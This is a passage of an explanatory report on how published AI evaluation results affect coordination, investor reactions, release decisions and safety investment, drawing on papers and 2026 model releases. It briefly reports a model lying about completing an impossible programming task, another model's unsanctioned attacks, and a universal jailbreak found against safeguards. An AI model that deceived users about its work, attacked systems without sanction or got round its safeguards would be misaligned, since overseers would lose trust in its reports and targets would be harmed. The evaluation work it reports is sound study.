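Suppose there is a 10% chance that the firm is safe. Even if the other customer leaves at once, a customer that waits for the alert expects to get at least:

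2 × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.9

This is more than 1 if c is below about 0.11. Both customers then wait, and a fragile firm survives.

The same news, that the firm is not doomed, would not prevent a panic if it came at the start. If the firm is at least as likely to be fragile as safe, each customer may still leave because it expects the other to. With the alert, each customer has to give up something to wait, so its choice to wait shows what it will do afterwards. The alert must also take into account whether anyone has already left. Otherwise, a customer could wait, hear no alert and then lose everything because the other had gone.

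The alert must come sooner when people see a smaller chance that they are safe from disaster whatever the others do. In one of Basak and Zhou's applications, foreign investors decide whether to withdraw money from a country that may default. If waiting costs them 5% a year and each thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the country is safe from default whatever investors do, the alert must come within about 74 days. If that chance is 0.1%, it must come within about a week.

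Investors who learn something new after the alert may act on it, so the announcer needs to send another alert soon after each new batch of information. Ten more batches after the first would require 11 alerts in total. Companies that run new private trials whenever a developer updates its agent might also need an alert after each round of trials.

Basak and Zhou assume that the announcer commits to its policy in advance, but they argue that an announcer who cares only about preventing a collapse would follow the policy even without committing to it. An announcer with other aims may not follow it. For example, a developer paid for every month its customers stay would have a reason to delay bad news. Even an honest announcer could raise a false alarm, which makes everyone leave and could destroy a sound firm. If the announcer often fails to warn of real collapses, customers have little reason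 to wait for a warning before leaving.

The method cannot persuade companies to start building on the agent. It persuades companies already building on it to stay because leaving is irreversible, while staying keeps their options open. For a company that has not started, building is the irreversible choice.

Bank stress tests provide some evidence from practice. American regulators announced their first one on 10 February 2009 and published the results on 7 May. Basak and Zhou cite several studies that found it effective, and one author who argues that European tests had a weaker effect because they came too late. They call the evidence on timing anecdotal. Regulators often combine stress tests with other policies, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the announcement.

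### When people stop listening

In these models, people take the tenth announcement as seriously as the first. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming AI results lose their influence if nothing follows from them. Writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he complained that developers often published worrying results and released the model anyway. If the model was dangerous, he thought, the testers should have objected much more strongly. If the results only pointed to future risks, dramatic reports about them gave people a reason to dismiss later ones. If o1 then did no harm, opponents of regulation could cite it as a case of testers worrying about nothing.

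Leicht gives no data on whether people's reactions have weakened, and developers have acted on some results since then, as OpenAI did when it restricted access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. But a reader can have a good reason to take repeated warnings less seriously. Suppose a company starts with a 50% estimate that a tester's warnings are informative, and that visible harm follows 20% of informative warnings and 2% of uninformative ones. After five warnings with no visible harm, the company should lower its estimate to about 27%, and after ten, to about 12%.

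If developers fixed the problem each time before anyone was hurt, the absence of harm is not evidence for or against the warnings, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Readers can tell whether this happened only if someone publishes what the developer did in response.

Studies of weather warnings give mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people evacuated. Residents soon learn whether a storm warning was right, but a warning about an AI model may stay untested for years. It is unclear which of these findings would apply to AI warnings.

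If readers do lose interest, the gains from repeated results could disappear. In the example with five published results, suppose companies gave each result half the precision of the one before. The total precision would then never exceed 2, and the threshold would never fall below about 0.43, however many results evaluators published.

Leicht suggests that someone should turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, which could range from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it, and say whether the results concern the current model or the direction of the technology. Readers could then check whether a warning had been wrong, instead of counting every harmless release against the testers.

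## How do investors react to published AI results?

Markets record share and bond prices every trading day, so these prices are the most detailed record of how a group of people responds to news about AI. Researchers have used them to study model releases and announcements of new capabilities. They have paid much less attention to evaluation results published on their own, and to whether investors are responding to the news or to one another.

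### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's price around the date of an event with the price researchers would have expected without the event. Suppose a developer's shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. An evaluator publishes a bad result on a day when the market falls by 0.5%, and the shares fall by 3%. The market accounts for a fall of 0.6%, so the other 2.4% is the abnormal return. Researchers estimate the usual relationship from an earlier period. They add up the abnormal returns over several days, because investors may hear of a result early or take time to understand it.

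A single event is weak evidence of an effect. If the shares' abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on ordinary days, it will be at least 2.4% in either direction on about 23% of those days. Averaging over 30 similar events reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 0.37 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation for an average fall of 2.4%. Studies often report a t-statistic, which is the average effect divided by its standard error. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the t-statistic is above 2 or below −2.

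A published result moves a company's share price only if it surprises investors. Suppose a share is worth $110 if a new model scores well and $100 if it does not, and investors think a good score has a 60% chance. The share's price before the result is $106. A good score raises the price by $4, and a bad one lowers it by $6, although the share is worth $10 more with a good score than with a bad one. If investors were certain of a good score, publishing it would not move the price.

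Finally, no other important news should arrive in the same few days. AI releases often fail this condition, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 launch did.

### Share prices around model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied 65 model releases between March 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 29 came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the paper calls frontier providers, and 36 came from other developers, such as Mistral and Alibaba.

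They first measured each listed US firm's exposure to AI, meaning how closely its share returns had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for market-wide movements. Their usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of global AI use. They then compared the most exposed fifth of firms with the least exposed fifth around each release. Retailers had the highest average exposure of any industry, while the chipmaker AMD was among the large firms with the most negative exposure.

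The table shows how much more the exposed firms gained, in percentage points, with t-statistics in brackets. Day 0 is the release day or the next trading day. The adjusted figures allow for the market and for differences in the firms' size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent performance.

| Trading days | Frontier releases, raw | Frontier releases, adjusted | Other releases, raw | Other releases, adjusted |
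|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.28 (1.19) |
| 0 to +1 | 0.70 (1.95) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.15 (0.86) |
| 0 to +5 | 1.73 (3.31) | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.98 (2.60) | 0.25 (0.72) |

Part of the raw gap of 1.73 points is unrelated to the releases. In weeks without a frontier release, the exposed firms still earned 0.34 points more than the others, or about 0.41 points over six trading days. None of the adjusted t-statistics reaches 2.

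Frontier releases had a larger gap than other releases in every window, but this could be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of releases as independent, their gaps over the longest window differ by 0.75 points before adjustment and 0.68 after it, with t-statistics of only about 1.2 and 1.1.

Roughly half of the raw gap opened before the day of a frontier release. Measured from five days before the release, the gap grew to about 3.5 points and levelled off about five days after it. Investors may have heard rumours or early scores, or developers may have happened to release models while the shares of exposed firms were already rising.

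Borri and colleagues did not test whether models with better scores had larger effects. Their calendar lists launches, many of which included more than a new model. GPT-4o came with a cheaper and faster service for software developers, and Google launched a platform for AI agents on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro.

### Bond yields and open models

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until repayment, so it falls when the bond's price rises. In theory, long-term yields should rise if investors come to expect AI to bring either enormous wealth or catastrophe, because both give people less reason to save. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around the time of 30 major releases by four AI developers between November 2022 and December 2025, and stayed lower for weeks.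 The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi published an earlier version of their study, which used 15 AI release dates from 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) notes that their estimates imply a combined fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term yields, or about 0.1 points per release, when yields averaged around 4.25%. He calls the size of the total a puzzle.

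Björkegren added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His sample has 23 open and 24 closed models, released between late 2022 and 2025. Relative to trend, the yield on 30-year bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 trading days before it. After an open release, it was 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points higher. When he combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

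The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Each window covers 31 trading days, so the average day in his sample falls inside about two of them, and he assumes that the effects of different releases add up. He also found that shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but many of these differences were too imprecise to rule out chance.

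Better scores alone cannot explain why investors reacted in opposite ways to open and closed models. Investors must also have cared about who could use a model. A strong closed model might raise profits for a few companies, while a strong open one might lead many firms to borrow and invest. Björkegren suggests explanations like these but cannot test them with yields alone.

### A fall that came a day early

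Some events resemble capability results more than a full launch does. In early 2026, Anthropic promoted its coding agent as a way to modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still depend on. This could hurt companies paid to maintain such software. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) studied how the news affected 31 firms: eight that sell maintenance and modernisation services, 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may use old systems, and seven software firms for comparison.

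The main event date is 24 February 2026. From the day before to the day after, the service firms fell by 6.39% relative to the comparison firms, and the banks, insurers and payment companies fell by 2.61%. But if the window starts on 24 February, the service firms fell by only 0.92% and the financial firms rose by 0.26%. Almost 5.5 points of the service firms' fall therefore came on 23 February, the day CNBC covered the story. Gong cites a Reuters report, dated 24 February, that IBM's shares had had their steepest daily drop since 2000. The event date therefore seems to be when the fall was reported, rather than when its cause occurred.

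Gong chose this date partly because it separated the groups most clearly. An event chosen for its large effect will tend to overstate the effect of a typical one. The pattern differed on the other dates. Around an Anthropic webinar on 27 January, the service firms fell by 2.22% and the financial firms by 0.97%. Around an Anthropic report on jobs on 5 March, the service firms barely moved and the financial firms fell by 3.06%.

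The comparison group is also a problem because it consists of firms such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, whose own prospects depend on AI. If the news raised their value by 2%, the service firms would appear to lose 2% even if their prices stayed the same. The eight service firms are in the same industry and faced the same news on the same day, so they provide much less evidence than eight separate events would.

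Gong describes the exercise as exploratory, but it suggests that investors distinguished between firms that sell the threatened service and firms that might save money by replacing old software. However, Anthropic's announcement was a claim about what a product could do, without an independent test result to support it.

### Scores, prices or publicity?

Two Chinese model releases allow a rough comparison between the effects of test scores and price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both scored close to the best models of their time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported unusually low training costs. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but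 it used more tokens per task, so running a full set of benchmarks on it was only 29% cheaper.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | no data | −35.1% |

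Taboga argues that investors took DeepSeek R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Kimi K3 as the arrival of another strong competitor. If so, a high score can hurt different companies depending on the model's price. However, there are no January 2025 share prices for MiniMax or Zhipu AI, so their shares might have fallen then too. The figures are also price changes not adjusted for other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed conflict between the US and Iran.

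Rankings may have contributed to Zhipu AI's fall. Before Kimi K3 arrived, Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Losing that place could have mattered to investors, but a stronger rival would have worried them even without a published ranking.

A single price change is hard to interpret. On 13 March 2026, Meta's shares fell by 1% in early premarket trading after *The New York Times* reported that the company's next AI model, code-named Avocado, had missed internal benchmarks. According to Asianet Newsable, the model did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 but not as well as Gemini 3.0, and Meta had postponed its release from March to at least May. US stock futures also slipped that morning as investors worried about the conflict with Iran, though the article does not give the size of the fall. If Meta's shares usually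 moved in line with the market, a 0.6% market fall would leave only 0.4 percentage points for the report to explain, and a 1% fall would leave none.

Even a clear abnormal return would not have shown the effect of the scores alone, because investors also learned about the delay and read that Meta executives had discussed licensing Gemini from Google. The information also came from three anonymous sources, so investors may have given it less weight than a published evaluation.

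Björkegren comes closest to testing whether investors respond to scores. He divided the releases by the model's score on LMArena, a site where users choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. He found no consistent difference in how yields responded to high-scoring and low-scoring models, or to models near and far from the best score at the time. But he used scores recorded on 4 August 2025, long after many of the releases. Investors also respond to how a score compares with what they expected, so a high score from a developer with a strong record may not surprise them.

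Björkegren's results also seem to conflict with the finding that yields fell mostly around releases that forecasters took as good news. He divided releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus had brought forward their expected date for general AI, and found no meaningful difference in yields. One possible reason is that he combined open and closed models, whose effects may cancel out. When he separated them, yields appeared to fall further after releases of closed models that brought the date forward, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

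Researchers could separate the effect of a score from the effect of a launch by studying results that appear later, as AISI's Zero Energy findings did. They could then estimate:

abnormal return = a + b × (published score − expected score) + error

The expected score could come from a forecasting site or a survey of analysts on the day before publication. If b is positive for a developer's shares, scores above expectations raise the developer's value. If b is zero but a is not, investors are responding to the publicity or to something else that tends to coincide with it. Estimating a and b would require many results of the same kind, since one point on a difficult test may mean more than ten points on an easy one.

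### Investors and safety results

Event studies of published AI safety failures are hard to find. One reason may be that some of the companies with the most detailed safety results have had no listed shares. For July 2026, Taboga had to use the prices of Anthropic and OpenAI futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, and warns that thin trading may make these prices unreliable.

Researchers could instead study listed companies that own part of a developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, but the effects on share prices would be small. Suppose a bad safety result lowers a developer's value by 5%, and the stake makes up 10% of the listed company's value. The company's shares should then fall by 0.5%. If their daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, researchers would need about 36 such results to expect a t-statistic of 2.

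Safety results can also move prices in either direction. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, its developer may have to restrict sales, while security companies may gain customers. The average price change across all AI shares could be close to zero even if investors paid close attention. Researchers would therefore need to decide in advance which shares they expect to rise and which to fall.

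*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts financial news by type of AI risk, including system safety and failures. A risk is priced if investors demand higher average returns for holding shares exposed to it. The paper argues that in the early years of adoption, many technical failures may affect only particular systems and their users. Investors can reduce such risks by owning shares in many companies, so these risks may have little effect on average returns. But a failure can still make one company's shares fall sharply, and an event study would detect that better.

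Company filings show which risks managers tell investors about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with two filings from the company involved: the one in force when the incident began and the next one. The filings cover system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that companies add a missing risk only where somebody can hold them accountable for the harm. An investor who relied on filings would therefore learn more about risks to the company than about risks to other people.

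These incidents happened in use, whereas a safety evaluation is meant to reveal problems beforehand. It would be useful to know whether companies update their filings after a bad test result, or only after someone sues. *Whose Risks Count?* leaves the connection between incidents and share returns to future research. If shares fell after incidents missing from the filings, investors had reason to want the information earlier, but if they did not, the companies may have been right that those incidents posed little financial risk.

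Share prices wouldn't reflect every use of safety results. An insurer might charge a company more to cover an AI agent that fails half of its prompt injection tests, and a lender might ask for the results before financing a product. Premiums and loan terms would show whether insurers and lenders use the results.

### Reacting to the news or to one another

Suppose a developer's shares cost $100 and an evaluator publishes a bad result. If every investor now thinks a share is worth $90, the price falls to $90. The price could also fall to $90 if every investor thinks a share is worth $95 but sells now because they expect the others to sell and push the price down to $90 within a month. An event study would record the same 10% fall in both cases, so the studies above can't show whether investors were coordinating or simply learning from the same news.

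Listed shares may also be the wrong place to look for coordination on good news. When other people buy a share, its price rises, which gives everyone except short-term traders a reason not to buy.

Funding for a new project is closer to the threshold model. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for a data centre and offers shares at a fixed price. If investors commit only $6 billion, the data centre never opens and they lose money. Each investor therefore has a direct reason to care what the others will do, and their purchases do not raise the price. Data on funding rounds, including failed ones, would be more useful than daily share prices, but developers have little reason to publish their failures.

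Delayed reactions hint that investors respond to one another as well as to the results. DeepSeek published R1's scores on 20 January 2025, but according to Taboga, share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. Anthropic had also promoted its agent for modernising old software before the service firms' shares fell sharply in February 2026. If investors already knew the facts, the later publicity may have moved prices by convincing each of them that others were about to sell.

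There are simpler explanations. Many investors may not have noticed the earlier information. In DeepSeek's case, there was also new evidence, because outside analysts had examined the model and the first usage figures had appeared. To rule these explanations out, researchers would need to study investors who certainly knew the facts already, such as funds that had discussed the scores in their own published reports. If those funds sold only after the story became widely known, and nothing new had emerged about the model, their expectations about other investors would be a more likely cause.

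If traders give too much weight to published results because they want to match one another, prices should move too far and then partly reverse. The existing studies show little sign of this in the short term. The gap that Borri and colleagues measured levelled off instead of closing, and bond yields stayed lower for weeks after the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. But investors may need more than a few weeks to discover that a result was misleading.

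Over a longer period, demand for chips did not fall, despite fears that cheaper models would reduce it. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Investors may have overreacted to DeepSeek R1, or they may have made a sensible estimate that turned out to be wrong. To tell which, researchers would need many results whose errors eventually came to light.

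An experiment could test for coordination directly. Researchers could offer professional investors a share in a project at a fixed price, with a payoff only if enough of them join. Everyone would receive the same evaluation of the AI model behind the project. Half would be told that all the other investors had received it too, and half that nobody else had. If investors responded only to the evaluation itself, both groups would join at the same rate. If a good result led more investors to join when they thought the others had seen it, their expectations about one another would probably explain the difference.

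Investors might also trust a public result more because others could check it. To allow for this, the researchers should compare investors who give the model the same chance of working well. They would also need nearly 400 investors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% joined after a private result and 60% after a public one.

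## Do published results change which models are released and adopted?

Developers usually see test results before anyone else, so a result can change a release decision whether or not it is published. As of 2026, there is good evidence that test results influenced releases, but little evidence that publishing them did. It is even harder to tell how much customers respond to published results.

### Similar scores, different releases

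In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to releasing models with similar hacking skills. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. By 24 April, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026).

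AISI tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before release. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI. On shorter expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 66.7%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5.

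These differences are too small to rank the models. If both could complete The Last Ones in 20% of attempts, their results would differ by at least two successes in ten attempts each about 39% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

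The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's results therefore showed both companies that their models could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but not how well the models would do against strong defences.

Each company also ran its own tests on harder targets, with different results. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend days looking for flaws in well-protected software, including browsers. It found credible leads but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated its cyber capability as High rather than Critical, the top level in its safety framework. Because the tests differed, they do not prove that Mythos Preview was better at hacking, but they gave Anthropic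 more reason to worry than OpenAI had.

OpenAI's decision also depended on its safeguards, which the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest to date. They block the riskiest cyber requests from ordinary users but allow vetted users to make some of them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Readers therefore had independent evidence of how well GPT-5.5 could hack, but not of whether its final safeguards worked.

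### Did the results cause the decisions?

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview because of its own cyber findings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction, and Anthropic still rated catastrophic risks as low. A company that gives up sales that its own rules allow probably has a reason to take the finding seriously, but it could have other reasons for the restriction too. Transformer quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI. Altman runs a competitor, so he has his own reason to play down the danger.

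Publication cannot have caused Anthropic's decision, because the company published its findings and the decision together. AISI published its evaluation after the announcement, though Anthropic may already have known the results. Anthropic says that testing by outside groups, including government organisations, contributed to its overall risk assessment.

At OpenAI, an internal version of the safeguards report informed the Safety Advisory Group, which concluded that the safeguards reduced the risks enough. Customers then read the published version as an explanation of that decision, but could not tell from it how much each result had counted. On a test by Irregular, the average success rate rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5, while the American institute's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer could cite the first result to justify caution or the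 second to justify a wide release. Readers would have better evidence of a result's influence if the developer had said beforehand which score would stop the release.

Published results did not drive two of OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models. On 28 September, AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, too late to influence the limits that OpenAI put on the model's cybersecurity features at launch. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to internal test results that were private at the time. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not delay its successor for long.

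By then, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic may have become more confident in its safeguards or worried about losing customers to OpenAI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that some sceptics thought the danger of Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. That comparison is only weak evidence that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview safely, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse and software makers had started fixing flaws with Mythos Preview's help.

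### A model of when to release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision as a game between an AI developer, a defender who maintains software and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. Whoever lacks the new model uses the previous one.

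The defender and attacker then race over 48 weeks to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about nine more weeks for everyone to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance of success.

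With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has an estimated 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw and a 26% chance per week of turning a known flaw into a working attack. With Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, these chances are 22% and 14%. A step with a 26% weekly chance takes an average of 1/0.26 weeks, or about 3.8. The times in the table are the sums of the steps' average times for a single flaw, leaving out attacks based on the patch. The last row assumes that the attacker does not get the new model before finishing.

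| Developer's choice | Average weeks until the attack works | Average weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the new model from both | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Release it to both at once | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Give it to the defender first | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both sides get the new model, the defender works faster but falls further behind, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. On average, the patch ships before the attack is ready only if the defender gets the model first.

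The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty of 0.05 units for each week it keeps the model from the attacker. One unit is the damage from one week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. With two flaws, the developer's payoff is highest when it gives the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with an immediate public release, this raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and incurs a delay penalty of 1.2 units.

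Most of these numbers are estimates or assumptions. Landolt and colleagues took the speed of patch installation from industry data, but had no direct measurements of how often each step succeeds. They had the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate those success rates from published evidence, including AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

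Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of chances for each of four model releases to allow for disagreement on the panel. With one flaw, giving the defender a head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the release. But one language model played all five experts, so they are likely to make similar mistakes, and their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty. The cost of delay is also an assumption. For Mythos Preview, a head start remained the best choice at every cost the researchers examined, but its ideal length changed.

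The developer in this game also weighs the defender's losses as heavily as its own. If it gave them only a third of that weight, it would gain 1.16 units from the 24-week head start and still lose 1.2 by waiting. It would then do better to release the model to everyone immediately than to wait 24 weeks, although a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

The game leaves out safeguards and competing developers, so we cannot use it to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI chose better. A competitor's release can also shorten a head start. GPT-5.5 reached the public about 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was much sooner than 24 weeks for attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. A developer that wants a longer head start may therefore need its competitors to wait too.

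Of the probabilities in the game, those for writing and testing patches affected the defender's losses most. AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 measured how well the models attack. A test of how well they write and check patches might help a developer make this decision more than another hacking score would.

### Who acted on the Mythos Preview findings

Project Glasswing is the clearest example of companies acting together after tests of an AI model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic assembled this consortium to make existing software harder to attack. The newsletter Hybrid Horizons lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners.

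The partners have good reason to work together. A bank relies on operating systems and browsers that it cannot repair itself, and it remains exposed if only some of their makers fix the flaws. Each partner's work is therefore worth more to the bank when the others do theirs. But the partners may also be tempted to leave shared software for someone else to fix.

The order of events suggests that publication did not bring the consortium together. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the model, its findings and the consortium in April. It had presumably approached at least some partners before the announcement, so they could coordinate through Anthropic without waiting for a public result to show that others would join.

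Mozilla reportedly used its early access to the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Landolt and colleagues say this is about ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla could do this because it had the model, whereas readers of Anthropic's report had only a description of its abilities.

Access also varied within the US government. In the week of GPT-5.5's release, Transformer noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, had no access. Without access, CISA could read the published findings but could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws.

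Organisations outside the consortium could still improve their defences. In its evaluation, AISI advised them to install security updates regularly, control access and keep detailed logs. To test whether publication mattered, researchers could compare how quickly these organisations installed updates before and after 7 April. They would need to separate the effect of the findings from that of the new patches, since a company may install more patches when more are available, even if it has read nothing about Mythos Preview.

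### Do customers follow published scores?

The 2026 releases give no reliable estimate of how much a better score increases a model's use, because a new score usually comes with a new model and often a new price. Surveys could help, but a manager who chose a model because a colleague liked it may later cite a benchmark to justify the choice.

Some customers have their own evidence before the scores appear. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, and Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its own code. Such companies may learn little from a published benchmark. Most others must wait for the launch, and testing every model would be expensive, so they may use published scores to pick two or three models for a trial and then choose between them based on the results. If so, a developer could gain many customers by moving from fourth place to third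 on a leaderboard, but might gain none by moving from tenth to eighth.

Researchers could measure how a score affects adoption when the score changes but the model does not. Suppose an evaluator finds faulty tasks in a coding benchmark, and correcting them raises one model's score by five points and another's by one. If the models and their prices stay the same and customers then move to the first model, the corrected score is a likely cause. Usage data from OpenRouter could show such a shift. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may respond more than a large company with a long contract.

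Researchers might also be able to measure the effect of a safety result published at launch. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This result matters most to customers who use the model for programming. If they upgraded from GPT-5.4 more slowly than customers who used it for other work, the result could be one reason. Researchers would first need to check that the two groups had upgraded at similar rates after earlier launches, because programmers may also care more about speed or cost.

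### When customers will pay for safety

A developer has a commercial reason to make a model safer if customers will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market with one developer and several competing firms that use its model. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, so the agency benefits from a safer model.

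In the main version of the model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The firm's own safety training is k, and the developer's is n, which starts at 1 for a model with no extra training. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's training carries over to the firm's work, and β determines how quickly further training reduces accidents.

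Each firm adds training until another unit would cost more than it saves. If the developer does more, the firms do less. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the developer's best choice under subscription fees is:

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

There are m firms, and the developer's bargaining power, φ, determines its share of the gains from the deal. A unit of training costs a firm λ and the developer λₚ. To maximise the industry's total profit, the developer should use the same formula without φ.

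Suppose there are ten firms, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and each unit of training costs $1 million, whoever does it. The developer chooses an n of 6.25, although 25 would be best for the industry. If each firm wants a combined safety level of 8, it adds 5.5 units of its own when n is 6.25 and 3 units when n is 25. Raising n to 25 would cost the developer $18.75 million more and save the firms $25 million in total. But the developer would receive only half of those savings, or $12.5 million, so it does not do the extra training. In this example, the products are equally safe either way, but the industry wastes money because every firm repeats similar work.

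Competition can increase spending on safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. If the ten firms sell fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each aims for twice the safety level that would maximise their joint profit. That is only about 3% above the best level for firms and consumers together, not counting direct harm to consumers from accidents. But adding competitors does not always make products safer, because each firm then sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

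Competition between developers has less effect in this model. Tsoy outlines a version with several developers in which switching between them is expensive for firms. A firm can negotiate a lower fee because it could turn to a second developer, but the amount of safety training stays the same. If switching were free, the developers would cut prices until they made no profit from serving the firms.

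The model also assumes that firms know exactly how much safety training the developer has done when they negotiate. If they could not observe it, the fee would not depend on it, and the developer would have no reason to do more than the starting level. Published evaluations can give firms some of this information, provided they believe the results. Suppose that in the example, fees rise only half as much for each real improvement because firms doubt the results. The developer's best n then falls from 6.25 to about 1.56. Since n starts at 1, the developer's extra training falls by almost 90%, from 5.25 units to 0.56.

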